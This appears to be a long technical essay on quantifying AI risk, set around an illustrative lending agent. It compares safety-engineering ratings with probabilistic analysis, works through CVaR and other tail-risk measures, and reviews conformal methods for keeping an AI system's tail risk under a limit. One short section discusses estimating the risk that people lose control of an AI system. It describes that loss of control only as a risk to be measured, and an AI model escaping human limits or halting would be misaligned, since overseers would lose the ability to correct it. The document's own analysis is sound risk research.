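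An engineer can use the scale before anyone has built the system, and it favours redesigning the workflow over telling people to be careful. It is also easier to audit than a guess about likelihood, since an auditor can check whether a lock exists. Gregorian and Yoo interviewed 23 people who work on risk in and around the Department of Defense and found that organisations meant different things by "low probability". Many also described risk assessment as a box-ticking exercise. A scale based on types of safeguard would help with the first problem, but people could still treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

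### Do the premises hold for a language model?

Leveson's point about software is weaker for the lender's agent than for a flight computer, because a tester can count a language model's errors. To test the wrong-recipient path, for example, the lender could give the agent 3,000 requests involving customers who share a name and count how often it picks the wrong address.

Even if the agent makes no mistakes, the test puts an upper bound on the agent's error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 3,000 clean runs the lender can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. With 500 such requests a year, it should expect at most one misdirected file every two years. The bound applies only if the test requests resemble the real ones and the vendor hasn't changed the model since the test.

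No such test would reveal the late-review path, but the analyst can estimate its probability quite easily once she has found it. Without a lock, a forged application that passes the checker and waits overnight for review always leads to a loss. The uncertain quantity is how many forged applications arrive, and the lender can estimate that from its fraud records.

Leveson's argument is therefore strongest for paths that nobody has found, because a total that omits them will be too low however carefully the analyst estimated the rest. The argument is much less persuasive as a reason to give no figure for a path the analyst has already identified.

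The lender may not need a precise figure. Suppose the lock costs $5,000 a year to run. It saves an average of $36,000 per forged application, so it pays for itself if there is more than one forgery about every seven years, and the lender can decide to buy it without knowing whether to expect one a year or ten.

The lender also cannot avoid judgements of size altogether. If its programmers have time to fix only one of the payment and email tools this month, choosing one implies a view about which path matters more. Leveson accepts this, as her work for NASA shows. Engineers had generated hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions, and there was no relevant history. Her team had experts rate how difficult, costly and effective the safeguards against each hazard would be. A program then combined these ratings with severity into an "Overall Residual Safety-Risk Metric".

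Leveson objects to estimates of likelihood but is willing to put a number on residual risk without them. Her metric is a weighted average of ratings. It can rank one spacecraft above another, but the lender couldn't use a similar metric to decide whether a $20,000 forgery detector is worth its price.

The argument from drift is sound, but it also applies to ratings of safeguards. A lock that staff override every week is weaker than it was on the day of the assessment, whether its strength was recorded as 3 points or as a 90% success rate. Monitoring the design's assumptions, as Leveson recommends, would help with both kinds of assessment.

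### The defence of probabilities

In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell (2025) agrees with Leveson that relevant statistics are often missing and that past events may not represent future ones. But she draws the opposite conclusion, and recommends using Bayesian probability where statistics are missing. Bayesian probability expresses how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, and that evidence can include data from similar systems, tests and expert judgement. The designers of the first nuclear power plants had no accident statistics for such plants, so they drew on experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines.

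The lender could start the same way, with the fraud rate at another company that uses a similar agent, and revise the estimate as its own cases come in. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how to do this for AI by combining an expert's initial estimate with new evidence such as a model evaluation. It also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure.

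Paté-Cornell also rejects the idea that probabilities must leave out human and organisational causes. Her model of an oil tanker that loses propulsion includes the quality of maintenance, which depends on the time and money that managers allow for it. It also includes the crew's skill, which affects whether the ship then drifts onto rocks. In principle, this is a good answer to Leveson's complaint about omitted causes. But someone still has to estimate how much a smaller maintenance budget raises the chance of an engine failure, and Leveson would say that such numbers come "out of thin air".

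But her ratings also depend on expert judgement, and she reports no test of their accuracy. The same biases could affect an expert who rates a safeguard's strength. The fairest comparison would be to have both kinds of expert assess the same systems and then check which assessments better predicted the losses.

Paté-Cornell's main objection to qualitative ratings is that they don't allow rational comparisons between risks and usually overlook dependencies. To find the probability that two events both happen, an analyst needs to know how likely the second is *given the first*:

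P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The table gives an expected loss of $6,000 a year for the lender's lock and alarm together, but this figure depends on the alarm still working when staff override the lock. If staff override the lock by marking the review as finished, the alarm stays silent because the file no longer shows an open review. The expected loss is then $12,000 a year, the same as with the lock alone, yet the pair would still score 5 on Gregorian and Yoo's scale.

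Drift is also less of an obstacle where there is a long record. Paté-Cornell describes an analysis of Japanese earthquake data since the year 840 that found earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more had become more frequent. Analysts could calculate the risk to a nuclear plant with either a constant rate or a rising one. The lender has no such record for its agent, so any trend it assumes will be mostly guesswork.

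Paté-Cornell and Leveson disagree less about where an analysis should begin. Paté-Cornell's first step is to list failure scenarios as completely as current knowledge allows, and STPA is one way to make that list. Leveson expects better scenarios to produce better estimates of likelihood, and concedes that engineers can calculate the extent to which redundancy reduces some hardware failures.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

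The most detailed attempt to apply this approach to AI is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation SaferAI. They built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They object to the usual practice at AI companies, in which a dangerous test result triggers a set of safeguards, because nobody then knows how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

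Each model estimates the expected damage in a year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attacker has to succeed at every step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Small improvements compound quickly. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of five steps succeeds 33% of the time, and one with a 90% chance succeeds 59% of the time. Errors in the estimates compound in the same way.

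The team first estimated each attack's risk without significant help from AI. For one ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the numbers would change as AI systems solved harder problems on two hacking benchmarks. The experts discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For all nine scenarios, the team also used language models to simulate experts. It then drew thousands of random values from the estimates to produce a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

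In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. But Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks, so data on success rates is scarce. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step.

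Some results also seem to be artifacts of the method. In the espionage scenario, AI appeared to reduce every part of the risk. The team attributes this partly to the simulated experts, who often expected little change but gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. The narrower ranges cut off extreme values, which lowered the average.

This supports Leveson's doubts about the numbers, but the models are still useful. Because the team published its estimates, a critic can point to the step that looks wrong and propose another value. Defenders can also use the models to see which steps AI helps with most, and so where they might concentrate, even if the total is far off.

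Entirely new attacks are harder to estimate. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the initial estimates for the number of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying them by any factor still gives zero. The team would have to choose new values with almost nothing to base them on.

### Loss of control

The same problem is more severe for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably limit or halt an AI system. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues argued that every stage of SaferAI's method fails there. Loss of control has no equivalent of the established catalogue of attackers' steps that analysts of cyberattacks can use. No catastrophic case has ever occurred, so analysts can't estimate a rate from past cases. Propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, are too immature to supply reliable inputs.

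A bound doesn't help much with catastrophes. If they occur at random at a constant rate, three years without one show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one a year. The lender's 3,000 tests gave a useful bound because the lender could repeat them easily and a mistake in a test would harm nobody.

Smaller incidents could provide some evidence, and Paté-Cornell recommends learning from near misses. But to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from near misses, an analyst needs to know what else would have had to go wrong. That requires the list of steps that Carlucci and colleagues say is missing.

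Jackson, Raman and colleagues addressed the question in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. They agree with much of what the sceptics say. Classical risk analysis assumes that engineers can identify most failures in advance, which doesn't suit language models used in open-ended settings. Benchmarks show whether a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident reports often don't show what the AI contributed, and experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate them.

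They still want quantitative models, because without them regulators can't compare risks, set measurable limits or tell how much a safeguard helps. They also think building a model is useful before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence. Leveson could accept that point, since an STPA does much the same.

Both sides of the disagreement include work by Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, an author of the cyberattack models, the June paper and the September paper. The two positions are compatible if a figure is justified for some paths and not for others. For the late-review path, the lender can count forged applications, overrides and dollars. For a loss of control with no precedent and no agreed sequence of steps, a precise probability would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever produced it.

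## What conditional value at risk measures and what it hides

Even if the lender can justify a probability for each path, it still has to decide how to summarise the losses. An average loss of $12,000 a year could come from a $40,000 theft in three years out of ten or a $1.2 million loss in one year out of a hundred.

Two standard measures in finance describe the bad years instead. Value at risk (VaR) at tail level α is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. At α = 0.99, both measures are $40,000 for the thefts. For the rarer loss, CVaR is $1.2 million, but VaR is zero because exactly 99% of years pass without that loss. By VaR, the rarer loss is therefore the smaller risk, even though it could close the lender.

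### Measuring the tail

For a random loss L, the exact definitions are

VaR_α(L) = min{x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α}

CVaR_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_β(L) dβ, with β running from α to 1.

The second formula averages the VaR over all levels above α. Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*, give both definitions and prefer the name "superquantile", which suits engineers who don't need financial terms. Many papers use the term "expected shortfall". Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that this is the same quantity as CVaR. They use α for the size of the tail, so their α = 0.01 corresponds to α = 0.99 here.

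Now suppose the lender has started using the agent for business loans too, so that a single loss can be much larger than before. Call one application's passage through the workflow a run. These are the possible losses in a run, with illustrative figures:

| Loss in one run | Probability |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.9939 |
| $10,000 | 0.005 |
| $50,000 | 0.001 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0001 |

The three kinds of loss add $50, $50 and $100 to the average, which is therefore $200 a run.

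At α = 0.99, VaR is zero because more than 99% of runs lose nothing. The worst 1% of runs includes every loss on the list, plus enough harmless runs to reach 1%. CVaR is therefore the expected loss per run divided by 0.01, or $200 / 0.01 = $20,000.

At α = 0.999, VaR is $50,000, because the probability of losing $10,000 or less is 0.9989, just short of 0.999. Million-dollar losses make up a tenth of the worst 0.1% of runs, and $50,000 losses make up the rest, so CVaR is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $50,000 = $145,000.

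This calculation counts only part of the $50,000 runs, because their total probability is 0.001 and only 0.0009 of it fits into the tail. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the result as a weighted average of VaR and the average loss above VaR. Tail-VaR instead counts all the $50,000 runs and gives about $136,000, while mean shortfall leaves them all out and gives $1 million.

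The difference is even larger at α = 0.99. VaR is zero there, so tail-VaR averages every run, including those with no loss, and gives $200. Lists with a few possible amounts are common in practice because analysts often work from scenarios or finite samples, as *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* points out. The name "CVaR" doesn't reliably identify the version either, since Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, uses it for the one that counts the whole boundary. If the lender buys software that reports a CVaR, it should find out which version the software calculates.

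The splitting is useful in practice because it keeps a small change in α from moving CVaR very far. If the lender raises α from 0.9939 to 0.9940, VaR jumps from zero to $10,000, while CVaR rises only from about $32,800 to $33,200.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

There is another way to calculate CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000):

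CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

It may help to think of t as money the lender puts in reserve before a run. Each reserved dollar costs one dollar. Losses above the reserve also cost money, and at α = 0.999 the formula multiplies their expected amount by 1,000. The lender looks for the reserve with the lowest total cost:

| Reserve t | Expected loss above t | Total at α = 0.999 |
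|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 | $200,000 |
| $10,000 | $139 | $149,000 |
| $50,000 | $95 | $145,000 |
| $100,000 | $90 | $190,000 |

The minimum is $145,000, matching the direct calculation. The best reserve is $50,000, which is the VaR, because of how much each extra dollar of reserve saves. An extra dollar reduces the expected excess by the probability that the loss is above t, and the formula multiplies that reduction by 1,000. Between $10,000 and $50,000 the probability is 0.0011, so the extra dollar saves $1.10. Above $50,000 the probability falls to 0.0001 and the saving to 10 cents.

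Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted to choose investment portfolios, and the formula let them find the VaR while minimising the CVaR. It is useful beyond finance because it replaces a tail average, which depends on how all the losses rank, with an ordinary average and one unknown number. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2025) treats CVaR as one of a family of risk measures with this form. Changing the function inside the expectation gives the others, including the plain average. The formula also underlies recent methods for keeping an AI system's CVaR below a limit.

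### What a sensible measure should do

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. If ρ is the measure, the properties for losses are:

- **Monotonicity:** if L₁ is never larger than L₂, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂).
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).
- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for any h > 0.
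- **Translation invariance:** ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a for any fixed amount a.

CVaR has all four properties of a coherent risk measure. VaR lacks subadditivity, as an example adapted from Acerbi and Tasche shows. A lender makes two loans of $50,000 each. Each loan has a 0.8% chance of a total loss, but the lender never loses both because the circumstances that would ruin one borrower would spare the other. At α = 0.99, each loan has a VaR of zero. Together they have a 1.6% chance of a $50,000 loss, so their joint VaR is $50,000, which exceeds the sum of their separate VaRs. Each loan's CVaR is $40,000, and their joint CVaR is $50,000, which is less than the $80,000 sum.

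With VaR, a manager can therefore hide a risk by dividing it into small enough pieces. The lender's runs are an extreme case. Each run has a VaR of zero at α = 0.99, but if the lender has 1,000 independent runs a year, its chance of at least one million-dollar loss is about 9.5%, so the VaR for the whole year is at least $1 million.

Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four properties for a small lender. It makes a $2 million loss twice as bad as a $1 million loss, even if the lender could survive only the smaller one. CVaR gives large losses more weight than an average does, but it gives every dollar of loss within the tail the same weight.

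Spectral risk measures let the lender give more weight to the extreme end of the tail. They have the form

ρ(L) = ∫ VaR_β(L) φ(β) dβ, with β running from 0 to 1,

where φ(β) is the weight on the loss at level β. Acerbi proved that a measure of this form is coherent if and only if the weights are never negative, total 1, and never fall as the losses get worse. CVaR satisfies this rule with equal weights above α and none below it. VaR breaks it by putting all its weight on a single point and ignoring everything worse.

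A mixture of CVaRs is also spectral, as Rockafellar and Royset explain. An equal mixture of the lender's CVaRs at 0.99 and 0.999 is $82,500. A workflow that loses exactly $20,000 in one run out of a hundred has the same CVaR at 0.99 as the lender, $20,000. Its mixture is also $20,000, because its losses get no worse further into the tail.

*Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) recommends such measures to people who are more averse to the worst losses than CVaR allows. But somebody has to choose the weights, and Acerbi found no purely financial reason to prefer one set to another. He regarded the choice as an expression of a person's own attitude to risk. The lender makes a similar choice between 0.99 and 0.999 when it uses CVaR, though one number is easier to explain to a board of directors than a whole curve.

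### One list from two workflows

None of these measures depends on what caused a loss. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) calls a measure *law-invariant* if it gives the same result whenever the probabilities of the losses are the same, and notes that every spectral measure has this property. A list of loss amounts and their probabilities is therefore enough to calculate CVaR.

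This is the mathematical basis of the complaint by Karim and colleagues that CVaR usually treats a system as a black box. Two different workflows could both have the lender's list of losses. In one, the million-dollar loss comes from paying out a large business loan before the reviewer refuses it. In the other, the payment tool always waits for the reviewer, but the agent occasionally attaches the wrong file to an email and sends thousands of customers' records to a stranger. Compensating the customers costs $1 million. Both workflows have a CVaR of $145,000 at α = 0.999.

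Adding a payment lock that nobody can override eliminates the million-dollar loss in the first workflow and lowers CVaR to $50,000. In the second workflow, the lock has no effect on the risk. Because the two workflows have identical lists, someone who had only the list could not predict which effect the lock would have, and choosing a spectral measure with different weights would not help.

The lender could try the lock and see whether CVaR falls. But with 1,000 runs a year, it should expect a million-dollar loss only once in ten years, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the lock had worked.

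Karim and colleagues write that most work on tail risk begins after someone has abstracted the path away. They conclude that the resulting estimates can't support a targeted choice of safeguards across a whole workflow. This fairly describes how people usually calculate CVaR, but it goes too far if it means that CVaR can't be connected to paths at all.

### Splitting CVaR by path

Suppose the lender records the path that led to each loss as well as its amount. In the original workflow, the $10,000 losses come from false records, the $50,000 losses from files sent to the wrong recipient, and the million-dollar losses from late reviews. The lender can then split CVaR into one contribution from each path.

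The mathematics comes from another formula for CVaR, which Rockafellar and Royset use:

CVaR_α(L) = max over Q of E[L × Q], where 0 ≤ Q ≤ 1/(1 − α) and E[Q] = 1.

Q is the factor by which the analyst multiplies each outcome's probability. At α = 0.999, the analyst may make any outcome up to 1,000 times as likely as it really is, provided the probabilities still total 1. CVaR is the highest average loss the analyst can produce this way.

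The best strategy is to start with the worst outcome. Multiplying the probability of a million-dollar loss by 1,000 raises it from 0.0001 to 0.1. That leaves 0.9 for the $50,000 losses, which requires a multiplier of 900, and nothing for the smaller ones. Once Q is fixed, the expected value is an ordinary sum, so the analyst can read off each path's part of it:

| Path | Loss | Probability | Contribution at α = 0.99 | Contribution at α = 0.999 |
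|---|---|---|---|---|
| False record | $10,000 | 0.005 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Wrong recipient | $50,000 | 0.001 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Late review | $1,000,000 | 0.0001 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Whole workflow | | | $20,000 | $145,000 |

This breakdown is much more useful than the total alone. At α = 0.999, late reviews account for more than two-thirds of the tail risk, so the lender should examine those first. In the second workflow from the comparison above, the same $100,000 would be attributed to the misdirected files, and there would be no reason to expect a payment lock to reduce it.

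The contributions depend heavily on α. False records account for a quarter of CVaR at 0.99 and none at 0.999, although they make up $50 of the $200 average loss at either level. Their contribution at 0.999 is zero only because these losses are too small to reach the most extreme part of the tail.

Contributions can also be ambiguous. If half of the $50,000 losses came from another path, the analyst would have to decide which of them fall inside the tail. Each path could then receive anything from $20,000 to $25,000 of the $45,000. A simple convention is to divide the amount in proportion to the probabilities, but the definition of CVaR does not require it.

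A bigger difficulty is that the labels depend on who assigns them. The lender's accountant would reasonably file Tuesday's $40,000 payment to the forger under "forged document", while an analyst who had drawn the control structure would file it under "late review". The total CVaR would be the same either way, but the accountant's table would give the lender a reason to buy a forgery detector, and the analyst's would give it a reason to add a payment lock.

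To choose the second label, somebody has to notice that the payment tool acted without waiting for the reviewer, which is the kind of thing STPA is designed to find. The arithmetic can't correct bad labels. If nobody has found a path and it has not yet caused a loss, it is missing from both the table and the total.

Even with perfect labels, a contribution can differ from the amount a safeguard would save. Late reviews contribute $100,000, but a lock that stopped all of them would reduce CVaR by only $95,000, from $145,000 to $50,000. The tail always contains the worst 0.1% of runs, so when the million-dollar losses disappear, more of the $50,000 losses take their place. The gap is small here, but it would be larger if the second-worst losses were nearly as large as the worst. A real safeguard may also work only some of the time or affect several paths. To find its effect, the lender has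 to change the list of losses and calculate CVaR again.

### Adding up the stages of a workflow

Because CVaR is subadditive, the lender can limit the risk of a whole workflow by setting a limit for each stage. The CVaR of the total loss is at most the sum of the stages' CVaRs, so if each stage stays within its limit, the workflow stays within the sum of the limits.

Suppose false records arise when the agent reads documents, misdirected files when it sends mail, and early payments when it releases funds. At α = 0.999, the CVaRs of these stages are $10,000, $50,000 and $100,000. Their sum, $160,000, is an upper bound on the CVaR of the whole system, which is $145,000. The bound is too high because each stage's CVaR is calculated from that stage's own worst 0.1% of runs, which differ from stage to stage.

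The bound also holds however the losses depend on each other. To see why this matters, return to the 1,000 runs in a year. The sum of their CVaRs at α = 0.99 is 1,000 × $20,000 = $20 million, which is far too cautious if the runs are independent. Rockafellar and Royset give a different bound, based on the standard deviation σ:

CVaR_α(L) ≤ E[L] + σ/√(1 − α).

If the runs are independent, this limits the year's CVaR to about $3.4 million. But runs that share a language model may not be independent. If the vendor changes the model and the new version repeats a mistake for weeks, losses could occur together and the CVaR could exceed $3.4 million. The $20 million limit would still hold as long as each run, taken alone, had the listed probabilities.

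The bound can mislead when each part is tested separately. In Tuesday's theft, every part would have passed its own test, giving four CVaRs of zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the stage losses to add up to the loss of the whole workflow. To meet that requirement, the analyst must measure each stage's losses inside the workflow or add the interaction between parts as a separate item.

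### When the preferred plan changes midway

CVaR can favour different decisions at different points in a workflow. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* notes that measures such as VaR were built for a single period, and proposes an additional axiom, dynamic consistency, which requires that judgements made at different times do not contradict each other. CVaR fails this axiom if the lender recalculates it at each step with the same α.

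Here is an illustrative example with its own figures. The checker flags 2% of applications for review. The lender can have the agent pay flagged applicants at once, in which case 1% of them turn out to be forgers who take $50,000 each. Or the agent can wait for the reviewer, who catches every forger, but the lender must then pay $2,000 in compensation for the delay. The lender compares the two plans at α = 0.99:

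| When the lender compares them | CVaR of paying at once | CVaR of waiting | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an application arrives | $1,000 | $2,000 | Paying at once |
| After the checker flags it | $50,000 | $2,000 | Waiting |

Before an application arrives, the chance of a theft is 2% of 1%, or 0.0002. Thefts make up only a fiftieth of the worst 1% of applications, so CVaR is $50,000 / 50 = $1,000. Compensation affects 2% of applications, enough to fill the whole tail, so waiting has a CVaR of $2,000. Once the checker has flagged an application, the tail is the worst 1% of *flagged* applications, all of which are thefts.

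The lender's plan already specified what to do with a flagged application, and the probabilities were correct. The preference reversed because the lender recalculated the risk over a new 1% tail after the flag. The order of the average losses stays the same. Before the application arrives, paying at once costs $10 on average and waiting costs $40. After the flag, the averages are $500 and $2,000.

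This could cause trouble for a lender that approves a plan on the basis of one calculation and lets the agent repeat the calculation as it works. The board approves a plan to pay at once, which has a CVaR of $1,000, but the agent then waits every time, so the actual CVaR is $2,000. Here the agent is more careful about theft than the board intended, but with other figures it could be less careful. If an unrelated problem cost the lender $10,000 in 2% of runs, the initial calculation would leave out the $2,000 compensation in the other runs because it would fall outside the tail. A later calculation that covered only those other runs would include the compensation, and might lead the agent to accept a small risk of theft instead.

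One remedy is for the lender to work backwards, first calculating the CVaR after the flag and then using that figure as the loss when it calculates the CVaR before the application arrives. Waiting is then the better choice at both times, but the risk of paying at once becomes $50,000, for an event that happens in one application out of 5,000. Each additional step can make the result stricter, because the lender selects the worst of outcomes that are already bad.

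Another option is to fix t in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula at the start. The agent then compares average losses above a fixed amount, and a ranking based on those averages does not reverse later. In the example, t is zero and the agent pays at once, as the board approved. This preserves the original plan, which helps only if that plan was good.

### Rare losses and heavy tails

The lender's list includes the probability of each loss, but in practice the lender would have to estimate these probabilities. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the average of the worst 1 − α share of a sample approaches the true CVaR as the sample grows. But the sample may have to be very large, because the events that determine CVaR are the ones people see least often, as Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*.

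Suppose the lender has records of 10,000 runs, or ten years of business. At α = 0.999, it averages the ten worst losses. If the records include one million-dollar loss and at least nine of $50,000, the estimate is $145,000, which is exactly right. But there is a 37% chance that they include no million-dollar loss, and then the estimate can't be higher than $50,000. If they include two million-dollar losses and at least eight of $50,000, the estimate is $240,000.

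The problem gets worse if there is no largest loss. A standard model for this is the Pareto distribution, in which losses start at some minimum m and

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a for x ≥ m.

The index a controls how quickly large losses become rare. If a is 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. If a is 1, it is only ten times less likely. The VaR is m/(1 − α)^(1/a), and averaging this over all levels above α gives

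CVaR_α / VaR_α = a/(a − 1) for a > 1.

The ratio of CVaR to VaR is 2 when the index a is 2, and 11 when a is 1.1. It is the same at every α, so when a is 1.1, the average loss beyond the cut-off is always eleven times the cut-off. With a minimum loss of $1,000 and α = 0.99, an index of 2 gives a VaR of $10,000 and a CVaR of $20,000. An index of 1.1 gives a VaR of about $66,000 and a CVaR of about $724,000. Small errors in the index can therefore cause large errors in CVaR. If the true index is 1.1 and the analyst estimates 1.2, she will calculate a ratio of 6 instead of 11.

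When a is 1 or less, CVaR is infinite. Any sample of real losses still has a finite average, so the lender's software would report a normal-looking number, but that number would tend to rise as more data came in and would never settle. Going back to the ordinary average loss would not help, because it is infinite too. Acerbi and Tasche rule this case out by requiring a finite expected loss in their definition. Rockafellar and Royset's standard-deviation bound already fails when a is 2, because the standard deviation is infinite there.

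Acerbi wrote that in real applications the integral that defines a spectral measure will always be finite. In a sense he must be right, because losses cannot exceed the amount of money that exists. But if the result is finite only because losses have a ceiling, it may depend heavily on where the analyst puts that ceiling. With an index of 1, a minimum loss of $1,000 and α = 0.99, CVaR is about $561,000 if the largest possible loss is $10 million, and about $1.02 million if it is $1 billion. No realistic amount of data from the lender's own runs would show which ceiling was correct.

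Chen and colleagues, like Yeh and colleagues, assume a known upper bound on losses in their methods for limiting CVaR. The lender can make that assumption true for payments by programming the payment tool to refuse any transfer above a fixed amount. It can't cap the cost of leaked customer records this way, because courts, regulators and customers will decide how much the lender has to pay.

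## Keeping tail risk under a limit, from single outputs to a workflow

A cap on payments also lets the lender set a limit on CVaR and adjust how much the agent may do alone until the system meets that limit, rather than calculate the CVaR of a given design. Researchers first did this for single outputs, such as one payment decision or one reply to a customer, where one number can control how cautious the system is.

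### Choosing a threshold from past cases

Suppose a fraud detector gives every application a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The agent pays at once if the score is no higher than a threshold λ, and sends every other application to the reviewer, who catches all forgers. Raising λ speeds up decisions but lets more forgers through. No payment can exceed $50,000, and the lender wants to lose at most $100 per application on average. (These figures are illustrative too.)

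Conformal risk control is a way to choose λ from past cases. Yeh and colleagues describe the standard version, which limits the average loss. The lender would follow four steps:

1. Collect calibration data, here 999 past applications with known outcomes that nobody used to build the detector.
2. For each possible λ, add up what the lender would have lost on those applications.
3. Add $50,000, the most it could lose on the next application, and divide the total by 1,000.
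4. Choose the highest λ for which the result is no more than $100.

With N past cases, a maximum loss M and a limit r, the lender chooses the highest λ such that

[L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ) + M] / (N + 1) ≤ r.

Here that is the highest λ at which the past losses total no more than $50,000.

The guarantee requires the 999 old applications and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose the lender knew all 1,000 outcomes and chose the highest λ that kept their average loss at or below $100. The new application is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss would also be at most $100. But the lender doesn't know the new outcome, so it assumes the largest possible loss, which leads it to the same λ or a lower one. Lowering λ never increases the loss on any application, so the limit still holds.

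The $100 is also an average over possible sets of calibration data. If the 999 included unusually few forgers, the lender will set λ too high and may lose more than $100 per application until it changes that threshold.

### The same method for CVaR

In October 2025, Yeh and colleagues extended the method to CVaR with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The lender fixes a reserve t in advance and replaces each loss L with

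t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − α).

The lender adjusts the maximum loss M the same way, then follows the four steps. CVaR is the lowest average that any choice of t can produce, so if the average for one t is within the limit, CVaR is too. A poor choice of t makes the lender more cautious than necessary, but the guarantee still holds as long as the lender doesn't use the calibration data to choose t. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing t using a separate set of cases.

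Limiting losses in the extreme tail takes a lot of data. Suppose the lender wants a CVaR of at most $10,000 at α = 0.999. With t = 0, the adjusted maximum loss is $50 million, and that amount divided by N + 1 must be at most $10,000. The lender needs about 5,000 past applications before the agent may pay anyone immediately, even if none of those applications led to a loss. No other value of t reduces that number. Collecting that many would take five years at 1,000 applications a year.

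The version for average losses also requires that no loss falls as λ rises. This requirement fails if the lender pays $2,000 in compensation whenever a review delays an honest applicant, because a higher λ means fewer reviews and so less compensation. For CVaR, Yeh and colleagues proved that some losses may fall as λ rises, provided that t is at least the largest possible loss at the lowest λ and at most the limit. At the lowest λ, the agent pays nobody immediately, so the largest possible loss is the $2,000 compensation. If t is at least $2,000, the compensation never exceeds it, so only the thefts affect the choice of λ.

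Exchangeability is much harder for the lender to ensure, because forgers adapt and the vendor may change the agent's model. In either case, the 999 old applications no longer resemble the next one, and the guarantee stops holding without any visible sign.

Yeh and colleagues tested the CVaR method on a simulated operator who trades electricity with a large battery, using λ to scale the trades. Average CVaR stayed within every limit they set and was sometimes well below it. At α = 0.99 and a limit of 10, for example, it was 6.6. They also trained the operator's price-forecasting model to account for the limit, which raised average profit by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with choosing λ after training. But they took the assumed maximum loss from their training and validation data, and an unprecedented price spike could cause a larger one.

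Their other test shows that a strict limit can lead to many false positives. The model had to mark tumours in medical images while missing at most 1% of tumour pixels on average. Choosing the threshold after ordinary training met this limit, but the model then marked up to 80% of the healthy pixels as tumour.

### Adjusting the threshold as losses arrive

Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. Their method changes λ after every case:

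new λ = λ − γ × [t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − α) − r].

The expression in brackets is the adjusted loss minus the limit. If the latest loss was too high, the system becomes more cautious, and otherwise it becomes slightly less so. The number γ sets the size of these changes. The method also updates t after each case, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

After T cases, the CVaR of the losses that actually occurred is provably at most r + C/√T, where C is a constant. This holds for any sequence of losses between known bounds, even if an adversary chooses each loss after seeing λ. The lender could therefore use the method against forgers who adapt.

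The result applies to the record as a whole, so it does not limit the next loss. A bad month could bankrupt a lender even if enough cautious months afterwards would have brought the total back within the limit. In a test on US share and bond prices from 1991 to 2025, tail losses stayed near the limit overall but rose somewhat during the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the turbulence after COVID-19.

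The constant C can also be very large. For losses on a scale from 0 to 1, the main term in Chen and colleagues' bound on the excess is about 13.7/√T at α = 0.85. At α = 0.99 it is about 2,550/√T, which stays above 1, the largest possible loss, for the first 6.5 million cases. This is a worst-case figure, and the method did far better in their experiments. But a lender with 1,000 applications a year couldn't rely on the proof at that tail level. The lender would also need to learn of each loss before making the next decision, but a theft may be discovered only when the borrower stops paying.

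Their main experiment dealt with toxic replies from a small language model, Llama 3.2-3B. One program scored each candidate reply for toxicity, and the system discarded any reply that scored above λ. A second program stood in for human raters, and the loss was the highest toxicity score it gave to any remaining reply. If none remained, the user saw nothing and the loss was zero. The researchers had retrained the first program on biased data so that its scores would differ from the second's. They took this arrangement from their earlier paper, *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), because human ratings are expensive.

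The limit on CVaR was 0.1 at α = 0.85. In one version the mix of replies stayed the same, in another it drifted towards more toxic ones, and in the third it both drifted and jumped unpredictably. After the first 100 rounds, which the researchers discarded, CVaR settled near 0.1 in all three versions, though it fluctuated more when the mix changed.

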